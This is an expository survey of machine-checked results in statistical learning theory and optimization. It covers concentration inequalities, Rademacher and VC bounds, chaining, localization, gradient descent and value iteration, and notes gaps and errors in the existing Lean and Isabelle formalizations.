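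Ying and Degenne added Doob's martingale convergence theorems to Mathlib (*A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, 2022). *FormalML* announces a Rocq library that also has Doob's convergence result, along with the optional stopping theorem, which concerns the value of a martingale at a random stopping time. The library also contains Dvoretzky's theorem on the convergence of noisy iterative procedures, an early result in the mathematics behind reinforcement learning.

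Isabelle was well ahead on the central limit theorem. For independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance v,

```
( X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ ) / sqrt(n)
```

approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Statisticians use this to put error bars on fitted parameters. Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin checked it in Isabelle in *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014). Their proof uses the characteristic function, the expected value of exp(isX), where i is the imaginary unit. For a sum of independent variables the characteristic functions multiply. With mean 0 and variance 1, the characteristic function of the scaled sum is therefore close to (1 − s²/(2n))ⁿ, which tends to exp(−s²/2), the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. Lévy's continuity theorem turns this into convergence of the distributions themselves.

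A Lean proof of the central limit theorem followed more than a decade later. In June 2025 it was complete except that it assumed Prokhorov's theorem, on when a sequence of distributions has a convergent subsequence, according to *clt* (2025), an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir. Coretto used a copy of Mathlib from February 2026 and still had to assume the central limit theorem for a derivative of the log-likelihood. Mathlib's documentation page *Central limit theorem* now gives a proof for real-valued variables with no assumed results.

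Brownian motion is the continuous-time counterpart of a sum of many small independent steps. Its value at time t is normal with variance t, and its path is continuous. Theorists use it to model training with small, noisy updates. To prove that such a process exists, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, first had to formalize normal distributions in many dimensions. They then built a process with the right distribution at any finite set of times, and replaced it with a version whose paths are continuous. Isabelle already had narrower versions of the two main theorems behind these steps. Degenne and colleagues planned to move all their code into Mathlib, but Reservoir (2026) still listed new releases of it as a separate package in August 2026.

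### From Hoeffding's lemma to McDiarmid's inequality

The limit theorems describe what happens as the sample size goes to infinity. A developer with 10,000 comparisons needs a bound that holds at that sample size, which concentration inequalities provide.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality used Hoeffding's lemma for an interval of length 1. In general, if X has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length c, then

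```
E[ exp(sX) ]  ≤  exp( s² c² / 8 )        for every real s
```

The proof uses the logarithm of the left-hand side as a function of s. The logarithm and its slope are zero at s = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, and any distribution on an interval of length c has variance at most c²/4. Integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most s²c²/8.

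McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function f of n independent data points, provided that changing the i-th point alone changes f by at most cᵢ:

```
P( |f − E f| ≥ t )  ≤  2 exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) )
```

The proof reveals the data one point at a time. Let Mᵢ be the expected value of f given the first i points, so that M₀ is the plain expected value and Mₙ is f itself. The sequence is a martingale. Once the first i − 1 points are known, the step Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁ has mean zero. It also lies in an interval of length cᵢ, because the later points are independent of the i-th and average out in the same way whatever it is. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds each step given the past, and the bounds multiply:

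```
E[ exp( s(f − E f) ) ]  ≤  exp( s² (c₁² + … + cₙ²) / 8 )
```

Markov's inequality and the best choice of s finish the proof, just as they did for Hoeffding's inequality.

In learning theory, f is usually the largest gap between population and empirical risk over the whole hypothesis class. With losses between 0 and 1, replacing one data point changes each empirical risk, and therefore the largest gap, by at most 1/n. The probability that the largest gap exceeds its expected value by t is then at most exp(−2nt²), however many hypotheses the class contains. For n = 10,000, the excess is below 0.013 with 95% probability. The expected value itself still needs a bound, which Rademacher complexity provides.

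*The Statistical Compass* (2026) justifies the martingale step in its proof of the closely related Azuma–Hoeffding inequality with the words "Hoeffding's lemma applied conditionally". In August 2025 Mathlib did not have this conditional version of the lemma. When Kiran asked about the inequality on the Lean chat server (*How difficult would it be to formalise Azuma-hoeffding?*, 2025), Degenne replied that Mathlib had Hoeffding's lemma and the martingale inequality for conditionally sub-Gaussian steps, but not the usual version for bounded steps. A variable X is sub-Gaussian with constant σ² if the expected value of exp(sX) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s. Hoeffding's lemma shows that a mean-zero variable confined to an interval of length c is sub-Gaussian with σ² = c²/4.

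Textbooks rarely give a separate definition of "conditionally sub-Gaussian", and Mathlib's took two attempts. Degenne first required only that exp(sX) have a finite expected value given almost any past. That was too weak to prove that a sum of such steps is again sub-Gaussian, because the conditional expected values can all be finite while their overall average is infinite. Mathlib's definition now requires the overall average to be finite too.

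Emin Karayel and Yong Kiam Tan added McDiarmid's inequality to Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs in 2023. Sonoda and colleagues proved it in Lean for their work on Rademacher complexity. The inequality is now part of StatsMLlib, which builds on Mathlib and has 90 modules and no `sorry`.

### Concentration for Gaussian data

McDiarmid's inequality is useless when one data point can change f without limit, as with normally distributed noise. For n independent standard normal variables X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), a different condition works. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes f by at most L·r. Then

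```
P( |f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t )  ≤  2 exp( −t² / (2L²) )
```

The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. For example, the length of a vector of 10,000 standard normal values is a 1-Lipschitz function of those values, and its expected value is about 100. The probability that the length differs from its expected value by 3 or more is at most 2.2%.

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized the whole five-step proof in Lean as part of a larger project on generalization.

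**The Efron–Stein inequality** bounds the variance of f(X), for any independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ, by the sum, over i, of the average variance that remains when only Xᵢ is random. This reduces a problem with n variables to n problems with one variable each. The Isabelle entry by Karayel and Tan also includes the inequality. The Lean proof needed a general lemma that replacing one coordinate with a fresh independent copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used that lemma more than 20 times.

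**The Gaussian Poincaré inequality** bounds the variance of f(X) by the expected value of f′(X)², for a single normal variable X. The proof replaces X with a sum of n random signs divided by sqrt(n). Flipping one sign moves this sum by 2/sqrt(n), so it changes f by about 2f′/sqrt(n). The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance by adding up the n contributions, and the central limit theorem turns the sum of signs back into a normal variable. The later links reuse this proof but not the inequality, because a bound on the variance is too weak for the final result. When L = 1, Chebyshev's inequality only shows that a deviation of 3 has a probability of at most 11%.

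Textbooks often skip the **density argument**. The limits above are easiest to justify for functions that are smooth and vanish outside a bounded region, but functions in learning theory, such as a maximum over several rules, often have kinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that these smooth functions can approximate any continuously differentiable function for which the function and its gradient have finite mean squares. For Lipschitz functions, they use local averaging, which smooths out kinks, keeps the Lipschitz constant, and changes the function by at most a constant times the width of the averaging window.

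Their paper makes a small mistake in describing the averaged function as vanishing outside a bounded region. This is false even for f(x) = x, whose local average is again a straight line. The mistake doesn't affect the final theorem, because the proof kernel accepted its proof.

**The Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality** replaces variance with entropy, defined for a nonnegative random variable Y as

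```
Ent(Y)  =  E[Y log Y]  −  E[Y] · log E[Y]
```

Like variance, entropy is zero when Y is constant. The inequality bounds Ent(f²) by twice the expected squared length of the gradient of f. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for random signs, extend it to one normal variable using the central limit theorem, and then extend it to n variables by showing that the total entropy is at most the sum of the one-variable entropies. The constant stays at 2 for every n, so n does not appear in the final bound. The Lean statement also requires f² log f² to be integrable, a condition the paper's prose version leaves out.

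**The concentration bound** follows by applying that inequality to exp(sf/2), a step known as the Herbst argument. With M(s) for the expected value of exp(s f(X)), calculus gives

```
d/ds [ log M(s) / s ]  =  Ent( exp(sf) ) / ( s² M(s) )  ≤  L²/2
```

As s approaches 0, (log M(s))/s approaches the expected value of f(X). Integrating from 0 shows that f(X) minus its expected value is sub-Gaussian with constant L², and Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

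Zhang and colleagues call this the first formalization of the complete set of Gaussian tools in any proof assistant. Their code is now in StatsMLlib, along with the earlier work on Rademacher complexity. The library also has Bernstein's inequality, which gives a sharper bound when the variance is small, and a version of it for random matrices. Affeldt and colleagues published a collection of concentration inequalities for Rocq in 2025.

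### What is still missing

The most serious gap for alignment theory concerns learners that choose their own data. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem provides the space of infinite trajectories, but in October 2025 Degenne noted that Mathlib had no lemmas for deriving facts about that space from the structure of the transition kernels. For example, if each kernel depends only on the latest state, the future should be independent of the past given the present, but users had to prove this themselves. Degenne considers such lemmas necessary for formalizing sequential learning algorithms. Without them, people must prove these facts again for every convergence proof in reinforcement learning and every regret bound for online training. One goal of Lean Machine Learning, a newer library, is to provide a general framework for learning algorithms.

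Error bars for models with several parameters need the central limit theorem in more than one dimension. A separate library, ProbabilityApproximation, contains a proof of it, along with bounds on how far the distribution of a finite sum is from normal.

Continuous-time models of training need calculus for random paths. Degenne and colleagues left the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale for later. formal-mathfin, a library for mathematical finance, now contains proofs of much of this calculus, including the existence of solutions to a standard class of stochastic differential equations. It has no proof that those solutions have continuous paths, and it lacks Donsker's theorem, which states that the whole path of a random walk with many small steps approaches Brownian motion. Proofs that approximate gradient descent by a diffusion typically need results of that kind. Five of formal-mathfin's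 results on Markov chains assume the conclusion that a textbook would prove.

Much of the other material exists but is scattered. Coretto found that the statistical libraries of 2026 were developed outside Mathlib, on six versions of Lean, and that only one builds on another. StatLean, one of these libraries, declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results. Anyone who needs theorems from two of the libraries may first have to port one to the other's version of Lean and reconcile their definitions.

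## Which generalization bounds have been machine-checked?

The first generalization bounds in a proof assistant date from 2019 and cover very simple hypothesis classes. According to the survey in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026), Bagnall and Stewart built a system in Coq that proves bounds for trained models. Their models have finitely many possible parameter settings, so the union bound is enough to prove these bounds.

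*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti et al., 2019) covers an infinite class, using an older version of Lean. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − d, given a number of examples that doesn't depend on the data distribution. A decision stump labels a number positive if it is at most some threshold. The learner is given numbers labelled by an unknown true stump and returns the largest one labelled positive as its threshold, so it errs only between its own threshold and the true one.

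The textbook proof picks an interval that ends at the true threshold and has probability exactly ε. The learner succeeds if at least one example lands in this interval, and all n examples miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, 299 examples bring the failure probability below 5%. But if the threshold value itself has probability 10%, every interval that ends there has probability at least 10%, so none has exactly 1%. Finding a suitable interval was the most technical part of the Lean proof, and Tassarotti and colleagues note that standard textbooks omit this step or get it wrong. Gupta (2026) makes the same mistake in an informal example about rectangles in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, the prose guide to a much larger Lean project.

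### The Rademacher bound

Few classes have such a convenient learner. Rademacher complexity gives a more general method, which Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, checked in Lean. Let F be a class of functions f of a data point z, with values between −b and b. The uniform deviation is the largest gap between a sample average and an expected value:

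```
G  =  sup over f in F of  | (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) − E f(z) |
```

Here "sup" is the supremum, or least upper bound, which replaces the maximum when the class is infinite. The proof first bounds the expected value of G and then shows that G rarely exceeds its expected value by much.

1. Imagine a second, "ghost" sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution. E f(z) is the expected value of its average. Taking that expected value after the supremum instead of before can only increase the result, so E G is at most the expected supremum of |(1/n) Σ (f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ))|.
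2. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th term. The two points are independent draws from one distribution, so the swap leaves the expected value unchanged. Each term can therefore carry a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. The triangle inequality splits the sum into one part for the real sample and one for the ghost sample. Both parts have the same distribution, which gives a factor of 2:

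```
E G  ≤  2R,      R = E sup | (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(zᵢ) |
```

4. R is the Rademacher complexity of the class. Replacing one data point changes each average by at most 2b/n, so it changes G by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

```
P( G ≥ 2R + t )  ≤  exp( −n t² / (2b²) )
```

With probability at least 1 − d, the uniform deviation is therefore below 2R + b·sqrt(2 log(1/d)/n).

For linear predictors f(x) = w·x, suppose the weight vector w and the feature vector x each have length at most 1. In a linear reward model, x could be the difference between the features of two answers, and f(x) the predicted difference in their scores. For any vector v, the largest value of |w·v| over all such w is the length of v, so R is the expected length of (1/n) Σ sᵢxᵢ. The products of different signs average to zero, so the expected squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ divided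 by n², which is at most 1/n. R is at most the square root of the expected squared length, so it is at most 1/√n.

With n = 10,000, b = 1 and d = 0.05, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.024, and the bound is just under 0.045. The bound is the same whether there are ten features or a million. The library also covers infinitely many features, if the user supplies the map from data points to features.

This bound applies to predicted scores, but developers want to know about losses. A contraction inequality connects the two by showing that applying a function with slope at most L to every prediction multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most a constant times L. The Bradley–Terry training loss, log(1 + exp(−f(x))), has slope below 1, so moving from scores to losses would multiply the complexity by at most that constant. But Sonoda and colleagues have proved contraction only for finite classes,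 and the class of linear predictors is infinite. They plan to extend the proof to infinite classes.

When the functions in F are losses, a bound on G also limits how far the population risk of the rule with the lowest empirical risk can be above the best in the class. If every risk estimate is off by at most 0.045, that gap is at most 0.09. If training stops at an empirical risk slightly above the lowest, the difference adds to the 0.09. The library contains bounds for both cases, along with bounds that use the complexity measured on the sample, which developers can compute without knowing the data distribution.

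### When the largest gap has no probability

Step 4 requires the event "G is at least 2R + t" to have a probability. For an uncountable class, that event involves a union of uncountably many events, one for each function, and such a union need not be measurable. Textbooks usually assume that it is measurable.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A classic theorem shows that if the VC dimension is finite and a measurability condition holds, every learner that fits its sample perfectly with a rule from the class will generalize. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) proves that the measurability condition can fail badly.

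Campos and colleagues build an increasing chain of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. Each subset has probability zero, but no event with probability below one contains their union. The chain must have uncountably many subsets, because a countable union of probability-zero sets also has probability zero. Each subset gives a rule that labels its members 1 and everything else 0, and the class also includes the rules "always 0" and "always 1". Because the subsets are nested, no two points can receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is one.

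Now suppose that the true label is always 1. The learner returns the smallest subset in the chain that contains all its positive examples. This subset fits the sample perfectly but has probability zero, so the rule is wrong on new data with probability one. This happens at every sample size, whenever all the sample points lie in the union of the chain. Another learner might still succeed on the same class. The new example needs only the standard axioms of mathematics, whereas a similar 1989 example by Blumer and colleagues relied on the Continuum Hypothesis, which those axioms neither prove nor refute.

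No reward model looks like this chain, but a formal proof still needs a hypothesis that rules out such classes. Different projects use different hypotheses.

Sonoda and colleagues reduce the class to a countable dense subset, such as the functions with rational weights. The reduction also needs f(z) to vary continuously with the parameters for each fixed z. The sample average is then continuous in the parameters, and so is the expected value, by dominated convergence. The supremum over the whole class therefore equals the supremum over the countable subset, which is measurable because a countable supremum of measurable functions is measurable. Scores and smooth losses meet these conditions easily, but error rates don't, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse which answer a reward model prefers and make its 0–1 loss jump.

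For such yes-or-no predictions, *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) instead requires the prediction to be a measurable function of the parameters and the data point together, which holds for linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks. The VC proof uses the event that some rule has a clearly higher error on the ghost sample than on the real one. The combinations of parameters and samples with this error gap form a Borel set, meaning one built from open sets by countable operations. Dropping the parameters to leave only the samples can produce a set that is not Borel. By a theorem of set theory, this set differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability zero, so it still has a well-defined probability. Lean calls such a set null-measurable.

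In 2024, Krapp and Wirth required the event itself to be Borel. Gupta shows that this excludes some harmless classes. Let A be a set of real numbers that is not Borel but is the projection of a Borel set, and for each a in A take the rule that labels only a as 1. If the true label is always 0, and the real and ghost samples contain one point each, x and y, the event is "y is in A and differs from x". Fixing x outside A turns this event into A itself, so the event can't be Borel. The project's front page, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, presents this as a correction of Krapp and Wirth, although Gupta acknowledges in the guide that their paper is correct. Both conditions hold for classes that people use in practice.

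*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the bad event with a measurable event that contains it and has the same outer probability. The outer probability of a set is the lowest probability of any measurable event that contains it. Lean uses this number as the probability of a non-measurable set.

That convention affects Gupta's formal definition of PAC learnability, which requires the event that the learner *succeeds* to have probability at least 1 − d. Campos and colleagues instead require the event that it *fails* to have outer probability at most d. These conditions are equivalent for measurable events. But a non-measurable set and its complement can both have outer probability one, so a learner could meet Gupta's definition while failing the stricter one. The usual proof from finite VC dimension gives the stricter guarantee because it bounds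 the failure event, but Gupta's definition alone does not.

### VC dimension and error rates

The VC argument also begins with a ghost sample. Once the 2n points are fixed, two rules that label them identically can't be told apart, so the union bound only has to cover the different labelings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class with VC dimension v produces at most (2en/v)^v of them when 2n is at least v. For n = 10,000 and v = 10, that is about 10³⁷ out of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable labelings. Gupta's guide derives

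```
P( some rule has a gap larger than t )  ≤  4 (2en/v)^v exp( −n t² / 8 )
```

A linear reward model with 10 features has VC dimension 10 as a classifier of answer pairs. If it is trained on 10,000 comparisons, the formula gives 95% confidence that its error rates on training and new comparisons differ by at most 0.27. With a million training comparisons, the bound falls to 0.033.

Gupta's Lean project contains 354 theorems and no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Its main result is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which shows that a hypothesis class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The Lean version adds several equivalent conditions, such as the Rademacher complexity shrinking to zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution.

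This theorem's definition of PAC learnability assumes that a single rule in the class produced every label. Human preference data violate this assumption, since under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the worse answer. For inconsistent labels, a bound should compare the learned rule with the best rule in the class. Sneiderman's *FormalSLT* (2026), a separate Lean library, contains such a bound, based on VC dimension. *From Agents to Axioms* (2026) describes a version of the library with 412 theorems and lemmas.

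VC theory also assumes independent data. An adversary who picks the questions can force far more mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner while keeping its answers consistent with some rule in the class. For thresholds on 1,000 ordered points, the adversary can force 9 mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the prediction wrong. For thresholds on all the natural numbers, it can force any number of mistakes, although the VC dimension is still one. Gupta checked this contrast in Lean. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* adds exact formulas for intervals and unions of intervals, also checked in Lean.

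### Chaining and Dudley's integral

For linear predictors, the Rademacher complexity came from a short calculation. Most classes don't allow one, and the usual substitute is the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the class. The centers of these balls form a finite set, to which a union bound applies, and every function in the class is within ε of a center.

Chaining improves on this by using many radii at once, each half the previous one. It connects every function to a fixed starting function through a chain of approximations, one for each radius. The fine approximations are numerous, but each step between them is short, so the random quantity changes little along it. Adding up the steps gives Dudley's entropy integral. Zhang and colleagues proved it in Lean for any sub-Gaussian process, a family of random quantities X in which the difference between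 two members at distance r is sub-Gaussian with constant σ²r²:

```
E sup X  ≤  12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ sqrt( log N(ε) ) dε
```

D is the diameter of the class. For averages with random signs, σ is at most 1/√n if the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values. Sonoda and colleagues' library also has a version for Rademacher complexity.

The Lean statement includes hypotheses that textbooks tend to leave out, some of which are essential because of Lean's default values. Zhang and colleagues define "sub-Gaussian process" by an upper bound on an expected exponential. When that expected value is infinite, Lean returns 0, which satisfies any positive upper bound, so the theorem needs a separate hypothesis that the exponentials have finite integrals. Their definition also sets log N(ε) to 0 when no finite number of balls covers the class, so the theorem must assume that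 finitely many balls suffice for every ε. Otherwise, the right-hand side could be zero for a very large class. The theorem also assumes that X varies continuously over the class, so that the supremum over the class equals the supremum over a countable subset, as in Sonoda and colleagues' reduction.

Dudley's bound scales well with n, but its constant is large. Zhang and colleagues checked that N(ε) is at most (1 + 2/ε)¹⁰⁰ for a ball of radius 1 containing weight vectors for 100 features. For the linear predictors above, with 100 features and 10,000 data points, this estimate bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.34 using a single radius of 0.01, and by 2.3 using Dudley's integral, even though the true value can't exceed 1. The direct calculation gave 0.01. Chaining removes a factor that grows like sqrt(log n), but with these constants it gives a smaller bound than the single radius only when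 n has more than 200 digits.

Chaining starts to help at smaller sample sizes for richer classes. If log N(ε) grows like 1/ε, as it does for functions of one variable with bounded slope, a single radius gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/3), while Dudley's chaining bound shrinks like n^(−1/2). If log N(ε) is exactly 1/ε for ε below 1, Dudley's bound becomes the smaller of the two at about 8.5 million data points.

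### Why localized bounds are sharper

All the bounds so far control the gap for every function in the class, including functions too bad for any sensible training method to choose. Localization limits the analysis to functions near the true one, f*. Zhang and colleagues use it for least-squares regression, where yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, the wᵢ are independent standard normal noise, and the learner picks the function in the class with the smallest sum of squared errors.

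Let Δ = f − f* be the learner's mistake. If f* is in the class, f fits the data at least as well as f* does. Expanding the squares gives

```
(1/n) Σ Δ(xᵢ)²  ≤  (2σ/n) Σ wᵢ Δ(xᵢ)
```

The mean squared mistake is limited by how well the mistake can match the noise. For linear functions of r independent features with a root-mean-square mistake of at most 1, the largest value of this limit is about 2σ·sqrt(r/n). This whole-class bound shrinks like 1/√n.

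But a small mistake can't match the noise as well as a large one. If the root-mean-square mistake is δ, the right-hand side is at most about 2σδ·sqrt(r/n). The left-hand side is δ², so δ² is at most about 4σ²r/n, which shrinks like 1/n.

To make this rigorous, let G(δ) be the expected value of the largest |(1/n) Σ wᵢΔ(xᵢ)| over possible mistakes of size at most δ. The critical radius δ* is the smallest δ > 0 at which G(δ)/δ is at most δ/(2σ). Zhang and colleagues prove that for every t ≥ δ*,

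```
P( mean squared mistake ≥ 16 t δ* )  ≤  exp( −n t δ* / (2σ²) )
```

The proof combines the Gaussian concentration bound with the assumption that scaling down a possible mistake gives another possible mistake. For r = 10, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, δ*² is about 0.004, so taking t = δ* bounds the mean squared mistake by about 0.064. This is no better than the whole-class estimate of 0.063. With a million data points, the localized bound is 0.00064, about a tenth of the whole-class estimate of 0.0063.

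The theorem measures error at the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a textbook corollary that extends such results to new inputs, but their two regression theorems don't include that extension.

The formal statement for linear regression has a more serious weakness. It bounds the mean squared error by C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. In the Lean code printed in the paper, `∃ C₁ C₂` comes after the sample size, the model and the estimator, so the constants may depend on all of them. This allows an easy proof that uses no learning theory. For a fixed n, one can choose C₁ large enough that the inequality holds with probability at least one half, and C₂ small enough that 1 − exp(−C₂r) is at most one half. As written, the theorem therefore gives no rate. The bound with the critical radius has explicit constants and doesn't have this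 problem. Moving `∃ C₁ C₂` to the front of the regression theorem would fix it, and the strategy described in the paper should support the stronger version.

Zhang and colleagues also treat regression with more features than data points, which is possible if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most some number M. After suitable scaling, every prediction vector is a weighted average of corner points, one or two per feature. The average of m corners drawn at random according to the weights has an expected distance of at most M/√m from the vector, so some average of m corners must be that close. With k features there are at most (2k + 1)^m such averages, so the covering number grows slowly with k. The rate for the prediction error with n data points is M·sqrt(log k / n) up to a constant. With M = 1, a million features and 10,000 data points, this expression is 0.037.

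### Bounds for repeated checks

PAC-Bayes bounds let developers favour some rules over others. Before seeing the data, they choose a prior P, which is a distribution over rules. After training they choose another distribution Q and make each prediction with a rule drawn from Q. In a standard version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − d for every Q at once:

```
average population risk  ≤  average empirical risk + sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/d)) / (2n) )
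```

If P gives |H| rules equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log |H|, and the formula is nearly the same as the finite-class bound. A divergence of 100 with n = 10,000 and d = 0.05 gives a gap of 0.074, however many parameters the model has.

*FormalSLT* contains a generalization bound that uses the variance of the losses in the sample and holds simultaneously at every sample size from 2 upwards. Ordinary bounds hold at one sample size fixed in advance. If a developer recomputes an ordinary 95% bound after each new batch, the probability that at least one of the bounds fails can be well above 5%. The library also has confidence sequences, which give one interval for each sample size, with a stated probability that all the intervals contain the true value.

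Some of the library's results do not assume independent data. In one example, two predictors forecast the same stream of events, and at each reporting time the user selects the one with the lower loss so far. The theorem bounds the selected predictor's average conditional risk, which is the average over all steps of its expected loss given everything before each step. On 8,224 observations, Lean checked an upper bound of 0.073 on the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

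This bound applies only to the past, and Sneiderman notes that it doesn't limit future deployment risk. Bounds on long-run risk need stronger assumptions. The library has such bounds for processes whose next state depends only on the current one and whose starting state gradually stops mattering. The user must either know the transition kernel or have a finite list of candidates, and if they use a list, the data must include every state. A chatbot's conversations with its users fall far short of these conditions.

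### What no project covers yet

The largest gap is in bounds for neural networks. Sonoda and colleagues list covering numbers for networks with bounded weights as future work, and neither *FormalSLT* nor Gupta's project lists a generalization bound specific to neural networks. The closest checked result for a reward model is the linear bound, applied to the network's last layer with the earlier layers treated as fixed features. It holds only if the earlier layers weren't trained on the comparisons used to fit the last layer. The libraries also list no bound for data from a different distribution than the training data, such as the answers a language model gives after training against the reward model.

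Measurability is only partly settled. Gupta leaves open how to extend the measurability argument from yes-or-no predictions to real-valued ones. The continuity assumption covers many real-valued losses, but not discontinuous ones.

Authors who need a bound that has not been machine-checked can formalize the rest of their argument and leave that bound out of the formalization. In *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, Lean checked the entire lower bound and a central theorem behind the upper bound. The paper states that the results imported from elsewhere and the final calculation of the upper rate have not been formalized.

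*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, describes its results as machine-checked with no axiom and no `sorry`. Its generalization theorem takes a classic 1998 bound as a hypothesis, as a table in the paper discloses. Lean's `#print axioms` command doesn't list hypotheses, so its output would look the same if the paper had proved the bound.

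## Which results on optimization and reinforcement learning have been machine-checked?

Generalization bounds limit the gap between empirical and population risk, but they don't show that training reaches a low empirical risk. Optimization theory covers that question. Convergence theorems have a similar role in reinforcement learning, giving conditions under which trial and error leads to correct estimates or to a good policy (a rule for choosing actions).

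### Gradient descent on a convex function

Gradient descent lowers a function f by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which f falls fastest:

```
x_{k+1}  =  x_k − α ∇f(x_k)
```

In training, x would hold the model's parameters and f(x) would be the training loss. Suppose f is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points) and L-smooth (its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved). If x* minimizes f and the step size α is at most 1/L, then

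```
f(x_k) − f(x*)  ≤  ‖x_0 − x*‖² / (2αk)
```

*Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves this in Lean as part of Optlib, an optimization library.

1. Smoothness implies that f(y) is at most f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖². For a gradient step this gives f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − (α/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖², so no step raises f.
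2. Convexity implies that f(x_k) ≤ f(x*) + ∇f(x_k)·(x_k − x*). Combining the two inequalities gives

```
f(x_{k+1}) − f(x*)  ≤  ( ‖x_k − x*‖² − ‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ) / (2α)
```

3. Over k steps, the distances on the right cancel except for the first and last, so the k gaps on the left add up to at most ‖x_0 − x*‖²/(2α). The last gap is the smallest, so it is at most the average.

None of these steps uses the fact that x* is a minimizer. Li and colleagues noticed this from the formal proof, and their Lean theorem holds for any comparison point. The theorem also states the bound for step k + 1 instead of step k, because at k = 0 Lean's convention for division by zero would turn the bound into a false claim that the starting point is already optimal.

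Some of the work went into basic definitions. Li and colleagues defined the gradient as a vector because Mathlib represents a derivative as a linear map, and Lean does not allow subtracting a map from a point.

Optlib also covers Nesterov's accelerated method, which computes each gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. Its bound after k steps is 2L‖x_0 − x*‖²/(k+1)². With L = 1, α = 1 and a starting distance of 10, the bound after 100 steps is 0.5 for gradient descent and 0.02 for Nesterov's method.

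A later part of the library covers problems whose variables come in blocks. In *Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in Lean that the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) converges to a solution for convex problems, under some technical conditions. ADMM handles two blocks joined by a linear constraint. It minimizes over one block, then over the other, then adjusts a penalty for violating the constraint.

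Their other main result does not assume convexity, which makes it more relevant to neural networks. It requires the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat a function can be near a critical point. Under this and some further conditions, a method that updates two blocks of variables in turn converges to a critical point, though not necessarily to a good one. To define critical points for functions with kinks, Li and colleagues had to use a number system that includes infinity. In Lean's ordinary real numbers, a lower limit of minus infinity defaults to 0, which would wrongly satisfy the definition's requirement that the limit be at least 0.

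By 2026, researchers were discovering new methods and checking them in the same project. After N steps, a method has used only finitely many values and gradients of f. A computer can therefore search for the worst case over finitely many numbers instead of over all functions. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, used such computations to design methods numerically. A language model then proposed exact formulas and proofs, which they checked in Lean. One new method guarantees

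```
‖∇f(x_N)‖²  ≤  ϖ⁴ L² ‖x_0 − x*‖² / (N+1)⁴,      ϖ ≈ 2.622
```

This improves the best earlier guarantee by a factor of about 1.35. *Lean-PEP* (2026) converts the results of such worst-case computations into formally verified bounds.

### Planning in a known environment

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. In state s, an agent takes action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the agent knows p and r, it can find the best policy by calculation. Value iteration starts from any guess v of the states' values and repeatedly replaces it with

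```
(Tv)(s)  =  max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]
```

If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, they differ by at most γδ after the update T, because neither averaging nor taking a maximum can widen the difference. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one v* with Tv* = v*, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

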